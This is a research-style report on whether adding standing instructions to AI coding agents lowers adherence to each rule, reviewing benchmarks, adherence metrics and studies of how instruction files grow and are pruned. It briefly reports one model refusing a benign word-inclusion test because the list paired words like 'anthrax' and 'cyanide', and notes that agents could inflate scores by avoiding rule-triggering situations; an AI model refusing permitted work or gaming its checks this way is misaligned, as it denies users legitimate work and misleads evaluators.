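# Do more standing instructions make AI agents follow each one less?

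## What standing instructions are and how adherence is measured

A standing instruction is a rule, preference or procedure that someone writes once and means an AI agent to follow in every later session, or whenever a given condition arises. "Run the tests before committing" is a typical example from programming. Developers keep files of such rules and add to them after mistakes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends adding a line when the agent makes the same mistake a second time, but also warns that files over 200 lines "may reduce adherence". The warning is plausible, but reduced adherence could refer to several different failures. Testing it requires knowing what text an agent receives, when it receives it, and what counts as following a rule.

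Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent as a large language model "autonomously using tools in a loop". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model sends it a prompt. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the result to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. This can go on for hundreds of tool calls before the model writes a message and the turn ends. The model can take into account only the text that fits in its context window, which is measured in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one.

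Each session starts with a fresh window. Whatever the agent should know from earlier sessions, the program has to put there again.

### What the agent receives before the first request

The maker of a product supplies its system prompt. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) examines the prompt that Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5.1 in its consumer apps. The prompt prohibits reproducing song lyrics, even when the user pastes them in line by line, and bans the words "genuinely" and "honestly". The published text is incomplete. According to the model, the apps add blocks on memory, web search, citations and file creation, depending on which features are on.

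Instruction files come from the agent's users. They are plain text files, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that a coding agent reads when a session starts. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* distinguishes four scopes: an organisation's file for all its staff, a user's file for all their projects, a project's file for everyone who works on it, and a private file for one person in one project. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, joins these files in order from the broadest scope to the narrowest. Memories are notes that the agent writes about corrections and preferences, and that the program later puts back into the agent's context. A skill is a packaged procedure, such as one for publishing a release. The agent always sees the skill's short description but opens the full text only when needed. Tool definitions describe what each tool does and which inputs it takes.

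Anthropic's *Explore the context window* follows one Claude Code session from the start, with token counts that the company describes as representative.

| Text | In the window from the start | Tokens | Only on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | All of it | 4,200 | |
| Memory | The first 200 lines or 25 KB of an index | 680 | The notes behind the index |
| Environment | Working directory, operating system | 280 | |
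| Add-on tools | Names | 120 | Full definitions |
| Skills | One-line descriptions | 450 | Full procedures |
| User's instruction file | All of it | 320 | |
| Project's instruction file | All of it | 1,800 | Files in subdirectories, rules for particular paths |

That makes 7,850 tokens before the user types anything. The user then asks the agent to fix a login bug, in 45 tokens. The agent first opens the main authentication file, which adds 2,400 tokens. Opening files in that part of the project also loads a 380-token set of rules on interface conventions, which its author restricted to that directory, and opening a test file loads a 290-token set on testing. The standing text is more than 170 times as long as the request, but it takes up only 4% of the example's 200,000-token window, and Anthropic now offers million-token windows on its recent models. Running out of room is therefore not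 the main worry at the start of an ordinary session.

Codex assembles its prompt in much the same way, although Bolin describes full tool definitions going out with every request. Each piece of the prompt has a system, developer or user role, in descending order of priority. Codex gives AGENTS.md the user role. Claude Code likewise delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt, and Anthropic describes it as "context, not enforced configuration". The model reads the file but might not act on it. A hook, by contrast, is code that runs automatically at a set point in the work and can block an action whatever the model decides.

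In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) took a census of 22,854 popular and active repositories (shared code projects) on the hosting site GitHub in October 2026. Of these, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file at the top level, as did 59.6% of the 89 most popular. Among repositories with either file, the median combined length was 818 words. A tenth had fewer than 163 words and a tenth had more than 3,010. The files contained at least one rule in 98.2% of these repositories.

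Zarzycki had language models split the files into 341,852 statements, or about 57 per set. In the average repository, roughly half the statements were rules, and the rest described the project or pointed to commands and documents. A typical large open-source project therefore gives its agents a few dozen rules, though very long files raise the average number of statements and the sorting is rough. On a sample of 60 statements, a human reader agreed with the models on which were rules and which were descriptions in 82–83% of cases, excluding pointers. The census also covers only top-level files, while a working agent also has a system prompt, memories, skills and tool definitions.

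### Where a rule can be lost

A rule affects what an agent does only if the program loads it, the model recognises that it applies, and the agent carries it out. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* gives the example of a repository with a general instruction file and a separate one for its payments service, where the rule is to test with `make test-payments` instead of the usual `npm test`. Codex collects instruction files once, at launch, from the top of the repository down to the directory where the user started it. If the user starts it at the top, it never loads the payments file. If the user starts it in the payments directory, the rule is loaded, but the model may not recognise that it applies when the task is to change a date function that the payments service borrows from elsewhere. Or the agent may run the right command early on, then edit three more files without running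 it again. All three failures leave untested payments code, so someone who looks only at the finished change can't tell which one occurred.

Loading failures are apparently common. When an agent ignores an instruction, Anthropic advises users to check first how the file loaded, because the usual cause is that it did not load, loaded from an unexpected place, or was overridden by another file. The company gives no figures on how often this happens.

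Adding instructions can also keep older ones from being loaded, in which case the model never has the chance to follow them. Codex stops adding instruction files once they reach a combined 32 KiB, or around 5,000 words of English, unless the user raises the limit. Claude Code drops everything after the first 200 lines of its memory index. According to OpenAI's *Agent Skills*, Codex caps the list of skills at about 2% of the context window. If many skills are installed, it first shortens their descriptions and then leaves some skills out. Claude Code by default reads AGENTS.md only where it finds no CLAUDE.md, and a private CLAUDE.local.md counts as one. A developer who adds a CLAUDE.local.md with a single personal preference therefore switches off the project's entire AGENTS.md for their own sessions.

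A rule can also drop out of the context during a session. When the session nears the limit of its context window, the program replaces the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. Claude Code then re-reads the project's main instruction file from disk, but rules for particular paths don't return until the agent next opens a matching file.

Recognition matters especially for rules with conditions. In Zarzycki's census, 54.7% of instruction sets tied some rule to a particular moment in the work, such as before a commit. Recognition matters even more for skills, which the model has to choose from a line or two of description. When a rule has loaded but still isn't followed, Anthropic blames vague wording, conflicting files, or a file so long that "individual rules get less attention". This report examines the claim about length, which Anthropic offers as advice to users without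 an experiment to support it.

### Two measures of adherence

Per-rule adherence is the share of occasions on which the agent follows one given rule when it applies. All-rules adherence is the share of answers in which the agent follows every rule in force at once. Suppose there are m answers and n rules, all of which apply, and let sᵢⱼ be 1 if answer i follows rule j and 0 if it does not. Then:

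- per-rule adherence for rule j = (1/m) · Σᵢ sᵢⱼ
- all-rules adherence = (1/m) · Σᵢ (sᵢ₁ · sᵢ₂ · … · sᵢₙ)

One broken rule makes the product zero, so the whole answer counts as a failure. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) calls the second formula "prompt-level accuracy". Its "instruction-level accuracy" is the first formula averaged over all the rules.

The two measures can change differently as rules are added. Suppose an agent follows each rule 98% of the time, however many there are, and breaking one rule doesn't affect its chance of breaking another. Its chance of following all n rules is then 0.98^n, which falls as n grows.

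| Rules in force | Per-rule adherence | All-rules adherence | Broken rules per answer, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% | 0.02 |
| 10 | 98% | 82% | 0.2 |
| 80 | 98% | 20% | 1.6 |
| 160 | 98% | 4% | 3.2 |

With 160 rules, almost every answer breaks at least one, even though no rule is followed less often than it was alone. Someone who saw only the all-rules scores would conclude that the agent was overwhelmed by the number of instructions. *SWE-IF* (2025), a benchmark for coding models, reports all-rules scores below 50% for most advanced models once there are three or more instructions. Following each rule 79% of the time, regardless of how many there are, would be enough to produce a score below 50% with three rules.

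The all-rules figures in this table depend heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. All-rules adherence would stay at 98% with any number of rules if the failures all fell in the same few answers, but it would be 80% with ten rules and could reach zero with fifty if they never fell together. Real agents' failures do seem to cluster. In *OctoBench*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models coding tasks with system prompts, project files, skills, memories and tool definitions, and wrote about 33 yes-or-no checks for each task. The models passed 80–86% of the checks on average but passed every check in only 10–28% of tasks. The best model passed 86% of checks, so if its failures were independent, it would have passed all 33 in under 1% of tasks, or about 8% if only half of the checks applied in a given run. It passed every check in 28% of tasks.

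All-rules adherence is the right measure for someone who cannot afford a single breach. It just does not show whether rules weaken each other.

The words "when it applies" in the definition of per-rule adherence also matter. If a test counts a rule about database changes as followed in a session that never uses the database, adding irrelevant rules raises the score. Ding and colleagues leave such checks out of the count, but they acknowledge that an agent can then improve its score by avoiding situations that trigger a rule.

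### The question, and what changes along with it

The question is whether an agent follows the same rule less often, on the same task, when it is given more instructions. To test this, researchers can measure how often the agent follows the rule with a given set of other instructions, then add more instructions and measure again.

The average adherence across all rules is a much better measure here than how often an agent follows every rule at once, but it can fall even when the agent follows no individual rule less often. If an agent follows ten rules 98% of the time each, and a team adds ten harder ones that it follows 80% of the time, the average drops to 89% even if the agent follows the original ten as often as before. The comparison therefore has to track the same rules, and it has to use the same task. Harada and colleagues point out that several earlier benchmarks gave different tasks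 to prompts with different numbers of instructions, so a lower score might only mean a harder task. They took 216 writing tasks and created versions of each with one to ten instructions, all compatible with each other.

The question is hard to answer because adding instructions usually changes five things at once. Suppose a team adds a section on pull-request descriptions, the notes that go with a proposed change to the code. In Zarzycki's census, such sections most often asked for a test plan. The new section increases the number of rules. It also makes the text longer, as it would even if it held only background and no rules. A full test plan may conflict with an older instruction to keep descriptions brief. In sessions that end without a pull request, the section is irrelevant, and the model has to find the rules that do apply in a larger body of text that mostly does not. When the section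 does apply, it adds work, since the agent must run the tests and write up the results, and this makes the session longer before some older rule applies.

If that older rule then fails more often, the cause could be the number of instructions, the length of the prompt, conflict between instructions, their relevance or the amount of work they require. Harada and colleagues designed their instructions not to conflict, but their ten-instruction prompts are still longer than their one-instruction prompts and require more work per answer, so number, length and amount of work rise together.

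### Deciding whether the agent followed a rule

Researchers can assign the ones and zeros with a programmatic check or a judge model. A programmatic check is ordinary code that tests the result, such as whether every line stays under a maximum length or whether the file contains a licence notice. It gives the same result every time, but code can't test many real rules. For example, some projects in the census tell agents that review code not to nitpick about style, and no simple program can determine whether a review nitpicks. For such rules, researchers use a judge model, which is a language model that reads the answer or the session record and decides whether the agent complied.

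Using a model as the judge can distort how much adherence appears to fall as instructions are added. Harada and colleagues scored the same answers with code and with OpenAI's GPT-4o. For prompts with five instructions, the code rated 57% of answers as following all of them, and GPT-4o rated 82% that way. For the longer prompts in the comparison, the figures were 21% and 66%. The measured drop was therefore 36 percentage points with code but only 16 with GPT-4o.

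GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later judges may well be better. Ding and colleagues averaged the verdicts of three newer ones, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The three ranked the models in nearly the same order, and for most models their scores for the share of checks passed differed by only two or three points. They differed more on all-rules adherence, where their scores for the best model ranged from 26% to 31%. Some of this difference is expected, because a judge's errors compound across checks just as an agent's do. A judge that wrongly fails 1% of checks will fail more than a quarter of flawless sessions with 33 checks each.

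## Why instruction collections grow and are seldom cut

Whether instructions weaken each other matters because developers' collections tend to grow. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, tracked individual instructions in files from 1,867 public GitHub repositories. A program split every saved version of each file into instructions and matched them from one version to the next, which gave 247,694 instruction lifetimes. In files with more than one version, the number of instructions rose by 226% on average. The median file ended with 39 instructions, and a tenth of files ended with about 131 or more.

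The average overstates how much the typical file grew, since the median file with several versions grew by only 19%. Nine files that grew by 19% and one that grew 22-fold would have roughly the same average. The count rose in 64% of the repositories whose files had changed and fell in 27%.

### Adding a rule is easy

In a survey of 99 developers reported in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026), 78% said they change rules to correct the AI's errors, and about half said they build their files by adding a rule when the AI gets something wrong. But when Cai and colleagues examined 511 rule changes in project histories, they attributed only 6% to correcting errors and more than half to covering new parts of the project or supplying background. Some of the growth therefore comes from projects having more to explain.

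Few changes removed anything. By their count, 322 of the 511 changes added a rule, 163 modified one and 26 deleted one. Only nine of the deletions were meant to remove obsolete or redundant rules. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, read 100 later changes to instruction files by hand and found additions in 66 and deletions in 19.

Organisations also write rules after something has gone wrong. Osadchiy (2011), in *The Dynamics of Formal Organization*, describes an established view that formal rules record lessons from earlier experience. Outside regulation can also lead to new rules. *Do Rules Breed Rules?* (2016) examines how it led the company Gasunie to create internal rules.

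### Deleting one safely is hard

Chakrabarti attributes the imbalance to people forgetting why they wrote a rule. A developer who has just seen an agent commit broken code knows what "Run the tests before committing" is for, and adding it takes one line. Someone who reads the file later doesn't see the incident that prompted the rule. If the agent has behaved well since, the rule may be the reason, or the agent might now run the tests without it.

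Deleting the rule to see what happens can mislead a developer, because rules overlap. Suppose the file also contains the rule "Never commit code that fails its tests". Deleting either rule might change nothing, because the other still has the same effect, while deleting both brings the old problem back. Testing each deletion separately would therefore make both rules look useless. To find the smallest file that works equally well for certain, a developer would have to test every subset of the rules. There are 2^n subsets of n rules, or about 550 billion for the median file's 39 rules, and each would need several runs because agents don't follow a rule every time. If the file recorded the incident that led to the rule, the developer could check only whether that problem returns.

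The number of tests grows exponentially only if the goal is the smallest possible file. A developer could instead delete one rule at a time, test the file after each deletion, and restore the rule only if something broke. That takes 39 rounds and would remove most of the redundancy. Finding tasks that trigger each rule is probably harder in practice, since a rule about database migrations looks useless if no test task involves one.

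The model expresses forgetting as a falling chance of deletion. Let a be an instruction's age, counted in commits (saved sets of changes) that touch its file. Someone deletes the instruction only if its reason is still recoverable and the instruction turns out to be unnecessary:

h(a) = e^(−ba) · s

Here h(a) is the chance of deletion at age a, e^(−ba) is the chance that the reason is still recoverable, and s is the chance that the instruction is unnecessary. Fitting the equation to the repositories gives b = 0.222 and s = 0.072, so the chance of recovering the reason halves every 3.1 commits. The chance of deletion falls from 5.8% at the first commit after the instruction is added to 0.8% at the tenth and under 0.1% at the twentieth.

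The share of instructions that nobody deletes is the product (1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · (1 − h(3)) · …. The chance of deletion shrinks so quickly that this product settles at 74.5% instead of falling to zero. If developers added two rules per commit and the chance of deletion stayed at 5.8%, the file would level off at around 35 rules. With the falling chance, it would keep growing by about 1.5 rules per commit, even if the work never changed. These calculations exclude commits that discard most of a file at once.

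Chakrabarti tested the forgetting model against several rivals:

- If developers deleted rules because they had gone out of date or lost their relevance, older rules should disappear more often. They disappear less often.
- If developers had a fixed amount of time for tidying, deletions should not increase with the size of the file. They do increase, though less than in proportion, and older rules are still safer after adjusting for file size.
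- If badly written rules disappear early and good ones remain, the chance of deletion would also fall with age. This explanation fitted much worse than forgetting in the main analysis.

The last of these is the hardest to rule out. In an alternative analysis of the same data, forgetting explained 66% of the variation in deletion rates and early loss of bad rules explained 54%, a difference too small to settle the question. Developers also delete their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, which is better evidence for forgetting. But nobody measured what the developers remembered, and both processes could be at work.

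### Most rules disappear in wholesale rewrites

Instructions are mostly removed in bulk. In Chakrabarti's data, 67.2% of disappearances happened in commits that removed at least three quarters of a file's instructions, and nearly a third of these rewrites left the file empty. Developers' commit messages offer little support for Chakrabarti's claim that files grow until agents become "non-functional". In 1,018 messages attached to rewrites, developers mentioned length or a need for trimming in 5% and never said that the file had stopped working. Such messages are often terse, so this is weak evidence either way.

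Files start growing again after a rewrite. Chakrabarti compared 52 files over the ten commits on either side of their first rewrite and found that they grew by 2.8% per commit before it and 4.8% after. The percentage is higher after the rewrite only because the files are much smaller by then. The median file, scaled to 100 instructions just before the rewrite, had gained 21 instructions over the previous nine commits, up from 79. The rewrite cut it to 27, and it gained 12 over the next ten commits, reaching 39.

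Laws can follow a similar course. Jennings, Schulz and colleagues (2005), in *Weber and Legal Rule Evolution*, studied a law that expanded and then rapidly collapsed into a smaller, tighter one. But the law expanded mainly through revisions to existing sections, whereas instruction files grow mainly through new instructions.

### Recording the reason

If instructions stay because maintainers forget why they were added, recording the reasons should make files shorter. Chakrabarti tested this on 184 writing tasks from IFEval, a benchmark with requirements that code can check, such as avoiding commas. Each task had two or three hidden requirements. In every round, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered a prompt, code checked two of the requirements, and a second copy of the model, the maintainer, could add or delete instructions. The maintainer received only vague complaints, such as that the response had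 the wrong number of sentences, and had no memory of earlier rounds. In one version, it could leave a note beside each instruction recording the failure that prompted it, the suspected requirement and the evidence. Later maintainers read these notes, but the model writing the answers did not.

After 51 rounds, prompts maintained without notes were on average 211.3% larger than the original set of instructions, while those maintained with notes were 1.4% larger. The prompts had 6.6 instructions without notes and 2.2 with them, but both versions met 44.0% of the requirements. The extra instructions therefore had no visible effect on adherence, at least in prompts this short. The original instructions met 85.6%, so the maintainers had failed to work out many of the requirements with or without notes.

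In a shorter run, maintainers who read notes from unrelated tasks cut their prompts just as far as those who read relevant notes, but their prompts met about five percentage points fewer requirements. Apparently almost any notes encouraged deletion, while relevant ones also helped the maintainer avoid deleting something useful. But free-form notes didn't reduce the size at all. The benefit of notes was largest with the most capable maintainer, Claude Opus 5. Without notes, its prompts grew to 6.7 times their original size. With notes, they were about half that size and met eight percentage points more of the requirements.

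These are small, artificial tasks with unchanging requirements and feedback after every answer, and models did all the maintenance. Chakrabarti also ran a test on real instruction files from 11 repositories where developers had rewritten the file. One model reconstructed the reason for each instruction from the repository's history, and another pruned the old file with or without those reasons. Claude Haiku 4.5 then attempted 37 tasks based on later commits. Two judge models scored each version of the file against the rules in the developers' rewritten file.

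| File given to the model | Instructions, on average | Applicable rules followed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rewrite | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| After the developers' rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Old file, pruned without reasons | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Old file, pruned with reasons | 92.4 | 44.2% |

Chakrabarti reports this as a 17.7% improvement relative to the weaker versions. Pruning with reasons gained 2.1 percentage points over leaving the old file alone.

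The model followed the rewritten file's rules more often when given the old file, which was four times as long. One would expect the opposite if longer files reduce adherence. But the task selection favoured the old file, because Chakrabarti kept only tasks on which the model had followed at least one rule with that file. The differences are also hard to interpret because there were only 11 files, each pruned once. Removing seven instructions on average lowered the score about as much as removing 84.

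### Many files hardly change

Other studies suggest that developers mostly leave their files alone. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, found that 73.8% of AI configuration files in a sample of 441 company repositories had never been modified, a figure Xu and Wu (2026) cite in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*. The figure covers settings, agent definitions, commands and skills as well as instruction files, and only 217 of the 441 repositories contained any of these. The repository histories covered about 14 months and ended in February 2026, so files added near the end had little time to change.

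A collection can also grow without anyone editing an existing file, as when a team adds to the agent's standing text by writing a new skill for each procedure. Repositories with agent definitions, commands or skills had 15.8 configuration files on average, compared with 2.7 in those with only simpler kinds, such as rules and settings.

In *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that 40.4% of 448 public instruction files had only one recorded change, and that the median was two changes per file. Their records come from a dataset of pull requests submitted by AI agents, so they miss changes that people made directly. The recorded changes added 4,297 headings and deleted 1,099, and additions outnumbered deletions for all 16 topics. In *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software*, Mohsenimofidi, Galster and colleagues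 (2025) found that half of an earlier sample of 155 AGENTS.md files had never changed. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues, by contrast, found that 59–67% of files, depending on the tool, had more than one commit.

These results are compatible with Chakrabarti's. The 226% average excludes files that never changed and is heavily influenced by a minority that grew enormously. Many files will show no changes if they are sampled soon after creation or if the record misses some kinds of edit. Most developers probably write a file and change it little, while a smaller number keep adding to theirs. All the studies that compared additions with deletions found more additions.

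### Does growth slow down by itself?

*Limits to bureaucratic growth* (Schulz, 1998) found that the more rules a large American research university had, the fewer new ones it created. The proposed reason is that existing rules already cover more of the problems officials face, so fewer situations call for a new one. This contradicts theories in which bureaucracy breeds ever more bureaucracy. However, even when fewer rules are being added, a rulebook still grows as long as new rules outnumber abolished ones.

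*The Dynamics of Rules* (March, Schulz and Zhou, 2000) covers the wider history of written rules at Stanford University, including how the university revised and eliminated them. Chakrabarti borrowed the statistical approach from this line of research and also considered the loss of the reasons behind rules.

Instruction files show the slowdown only in part. Each time the number of versions of a file doubles, the share of its added instructions that cover anything new falls by 5.9 percentage points. More of the additions restate old instructions, often ones that a rewrite had removed. But the number of additions per commit rises slightly as files get larger, by about 10% for each doubling in size. The comparison with Schulz is loose because the university's rate was measured over time, not per commit, and a large file might receive fewer commits per month.

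One possible reason for the difference is that officials can stretch an old rule to cover a new case. Schulz found this very common, according to a summary on the website Business Psychology - Latest Findings. A developer whose agent has just ignored or misapplied a rule has more reason to write another one. Organisations also keep revising the rules they have. Osadchiy cites a German bank that changed its 246 personnel rules 655 times in 18 years. Schulz reportedly distrusted stretched rules because they were written for other problems, and suggested that every rule should expire on a set date unless someone renews it.

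## What happens to each rule as the number of rules rises

If developers keep adding rules and seldom remove any, the effect of each new rule on the older ones matters. In most experiments on this, researchers give a model a single writing or coding task with a list of rules, check the answer with code, and repeat the test with a longer list. These tests don't involve agents or instruction files, and they leave out much of what happens in a working session, but they let researchers count exactly how many rules the model follows, with lists ranging from one rule to several thousand.

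Two test results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appear to conflict. In one test, the model included 99% of 5,000 required words in a single report. In the other, it had seven rules to follow and broke at least one in more than half of its answers.

### Hundreds of required words

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFScale, a test in which a model writes a business report that has to contain certain words. Each rule has the form "Include the exact word" followed by a term from company filings, such as "accountability". The researchers tested 20 models on lists of 10 to 500 words, in steps of ten, with five random selections of words at each length. Code searched each report for the exact words, so "accountable" did not count as "accountability". Because the rules are all of one kind and the selections were matched for difficulty, the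 share of words included is a fair measure of how often a model follows each rule.

With 500 words, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 68% of them. As the number of words rose, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, stayed almost perfect up to 150 words or more and then declined. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined steadily from the start. Weaker models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku dropped steeply early on and levelled off at 7–15%.

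Jaroslawicz and colleagues also compared errors in the first and last thirds of each list. The two were similar in short lists. In lists of around 150 to 200 words, the models missed late words noticeably more often than early ones. Beyond 300 words, the difference shrank because the models were missing words throughout the list.

The test seems to be the origin of a rule of thumb that models can't follow more than 150–200 instructions. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI agents, heard that figure in a conference talk and reran the test in May 2026 to see whether it still held. It reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a post that also promotes its product. Arize first repeated the test on three of the original models, and its scores were within three percentage points of the published ones for short lists and within about ten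 points for 500 words. Newer models then included all 500 words, so Arize expanded the vocabulary to 10,000.

GPT-5.5 included 99% of the required words in lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the weakest of the four new models, began to miss words when lists reached around 750 and missed nearly half the words in a list of 2,000. Some failures on the longest lists had little to do with losing track of rules. Claude Opus 4.7 refused to answer when a list combined words like "anthrax" and "cyanide", until Arize filtered the vocabulary. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote almost no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and explained that a coherent report with thousands of required words wouldn't fit.

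Arize acknowledges that its test of whether models include required words is only a stand-in for following instructions in general, and that the limits differ widely between models. Its evidence is also thin in places. For example, GPT-5.5's entire curve is based on 92 calls to the model. Nobody appears to have published an independent rerun on later models. Still, the old figure of 150–200 is clearly out of date for this kind of rule.

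### Each rule becomes less reliable

When rules are of different kinds, adherence starts to fall much sooner. In the writing tasks of Harada and colleagues, with rules on matters such as length, letter case and bullet points, the scores were:

| Model | Per-rule adherence, 1 rule | Per-rule adherence, 10 rules | All-rules adherence, 10 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 100% | 98% | 78% |
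| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80% | 55% | 0% |

The two measures are the same with a single rule, so GPT-4o's all-rules adherence started at 94% and fell to 21%. Scoring by GPT-4o instead of code would have shown less than half of that fall.

Compounding accounts for only part of the drop. If GPT-4o had kept following each rule 94% of the time, with independent failures, it would have followed all ten in 0.94^10 = 54% of answers. At 85% per rule, the same calculation gives 20%, close to the measured 21%.

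Harada and colleagues found that rules became less reliable when combined, even after accounting for which rules each prompt contained. They needed to account for this because a harder mix of rules could produce the same pattern. GPT-4o's success rate with a single rule is about 90% when averaged equally over the 15 kinds of rule, so the one-rule prompts that gave 94% probably contained more than their share of easy ones. A prompt with ten rules has to use most of the 15. To predict how often a model would follow every rule in a prompt, they multiplied the success rates those rules had alone. For ten rules, the predictions missed by 34 percentage points on average across six models. The error dropped to two points when they used success rates measured with ten rules in force, so treating failures as independent worked well once the change in each rule's reliability was taken into account.

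An average can also hide a steep drop in adherence to one rule. Harada and colleagues gave models Python problems with up to six style rules, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average adherence per rule fell from 96% to 80%. Much of that drop came from a rule limiting lines to 79 characters, which the model followed 97% of the time when it was the only rule and 2% of the time alongside the other five. Gemini 1.5 Pro's adherence to the same rule fell from 99% to 20%. GPT-4o's average across the rules didn't fall at all.

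### Working back from flawless answers

All these models are now old, and ten rules is fewer than a typical project file contains. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, on writing a short essay under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were in every list: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a required first word, a required closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or banned individual words. Each model wrote 160 essays for every list length, and code checked the essays against the rules.

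With 80 rules, no model followed every rule in more than 2% of its essays, whatever the format of the list. Eliav mainly reports these all-rules scores, but we can use them to roughly estimate per-rule adherence. If all the rules are equally reliable and failures are independent, per-rule adherence is the nth root of the all-rules score for n rules. Sonnet 5's all-rules score with ten rules was 0.938, so its estimated per-rule adherence is 0.938^(1/10) ≈ 0.994.

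| Rules | All-rules adherence, measured | Per-rule adherence, implied | All-rules adherence if each rule had stayed at 99.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 99.4% | 93.8% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 98.6% | 88% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 96.5% | 77% |
| 80 | 0% | 95% at most | 60% |

The last column shows the effect of compounding alone, if compliance with each rule had not declined. With 40 rules, Sonnet 5 would have written flawless essays 77% of the time, but it did so only 24% of the time. The limit of 95% in the last row allows for luck, since a model with a true success rate of up to about 2% could easily fail 160 times in a row.

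The estimate assumes that rules are broken independently. At ten rules, 6.2% of the essays failed, so per-rule adherence was between 93.8%, if each failed essay broke every rule, and 99.4%, if each broke only one. At 40 rules, per-rule adherence was at most 98.1%, if each failed essay broke only one rule. It is therefore just possible that per-rule adherence never fell, but the failed essays would have had to break about three rules each at ten rules and only one each at 40. That would be an odd pattern, although some failures do involve many rules at once. Gemini Flash often returned no essay when it received long lists as prose or as a table, only a fragment of what looked like its notes on checking the rules.

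The decline is probably larger than it looks because the mix of rules changes as the list grows. Eliav describes the five fixed rules as harder than the word rules, and they make up half of a ten-rule list but only an eighth of a 40-rule list. The average rule therefore gets easier, so implied adherence would have risen if the model had kept following each kind of rule as reliably as before.

Eliav also looked at the five fixed rules separately and found that the share of essays following all five fell to near zero by 80 rules, as it did for the full list. This comparison is close to ideal because only the other rules change. With ten rules on the list, Sonnet 5 must have followed all five fixed rules in at least 93.8% of essays, because that share followed all ten. Eliav doesn't report which of the five failed, but the word-count range is an obvious candidate once the model has dozens of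 compulsory words to fit in.

### Some rules fail much sooner than others

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models up to 12 rules at a time, drawn from 36 kinds. Some are ordinary, such as writing a given number of paragraphs. Others are puzzles, such as a sentence that correctly states its own number of words. Code checked every answer, and average per-rule adherence with k rules closely followed this formula:

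per-rule adherence = 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

Each extra rule thus reduced adherence by about 8% relative to its previous level. Average adherence was 72% for a rule on its own, 41% with eight rules and about 30% with 12. Vasileva fitted the formula to lists of up to eight rules, and it predicted the results for nine to 12 with an average error of 0.2 percentage points.

The low starting point reflects weak models as well as hard rules. In a follow-up on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, adherence started at 93%, and each extra rule reduced it to 94.8% of its previous level, which gives 64% with eight rules. Vasileva also found that the limit on how much text a model may generate affected the scores, so some failures in the main test may be answers that reached that limit.

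Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent, because the correlation between two rules' failures averaged only 0.067. But with eight rules, the models followed all of them in 5.7% of answers, whereas independent failures at the pooled rate of 41% compliance per rule would predict under 0.1%. Pooling very unequal models explains at least part of the gap. GPT-5.5 produced mostly flawless answers with up to six rules, while Kimi K2.6 failed more than half the time with one, and nearly all the flawless answers came from the strong models. When rules did fail together, they usually depended on the same feature of the text. For instance, an answer with the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that relies on that number.

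Compliance fell much more for some kinds of rule than for others. Models got the number of paragraphs right almost every time when that was the only rule, but only 40% of the time averaged over lists of all lengths. They avoided a banned word 98% of the time when that was the only rule, and 90% of the time averaged over all lengths. The rules that declined fastest tended to be those that models missed narrowly, for example by writing 48 words when the rule asked for 50. Vasileva interprets this as a model understanding the rule but failing to keep to it while writing. A ban on one word gives the model much less to keep track of.

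### Does the task itself get harder?

Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, objects that most of these experiments don't separate a model's limits from the growing difficulty of the task. Rules such as a word limit, a number of paragraphs and a list of banned words all apply to the same text, so each new rule leaves fewer acceptable answers, even if the rules are compatible. Kutomanov's example is the 79-character limit from the coding test, which is trivial for a short function but may be awkward once the file also needs a licence notice and explanatory comments. The scores don't show how much of the fall from 97% to 2% comes from the model losing track of the rule and how much from the rule becoming harder to satisfy.

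The program that assembled Vasileva's lists threw away about 98% of random combinations of 12 rules because no text could satisfy them. The combinations it kept could be satisfied, but many presumably left few ways to do so. Vasileva checked that the rules in long lists were no harder, when given alone, than those in short lists, but that check doesn't measure how hard the rules are to satisfy together.

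Required words are easier to combine, but they have the same problem in extreme cases. In the original IFScale test, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens for a list of 500 words, so roughly every third word had to be a required one. Jaroslawicz and colleagues rejected reports that were bare lists or made no sense. Without that condition, as Kutomanov points out, a model could copy out the list, so the difficulty comes largely from writing something coherent around the words.

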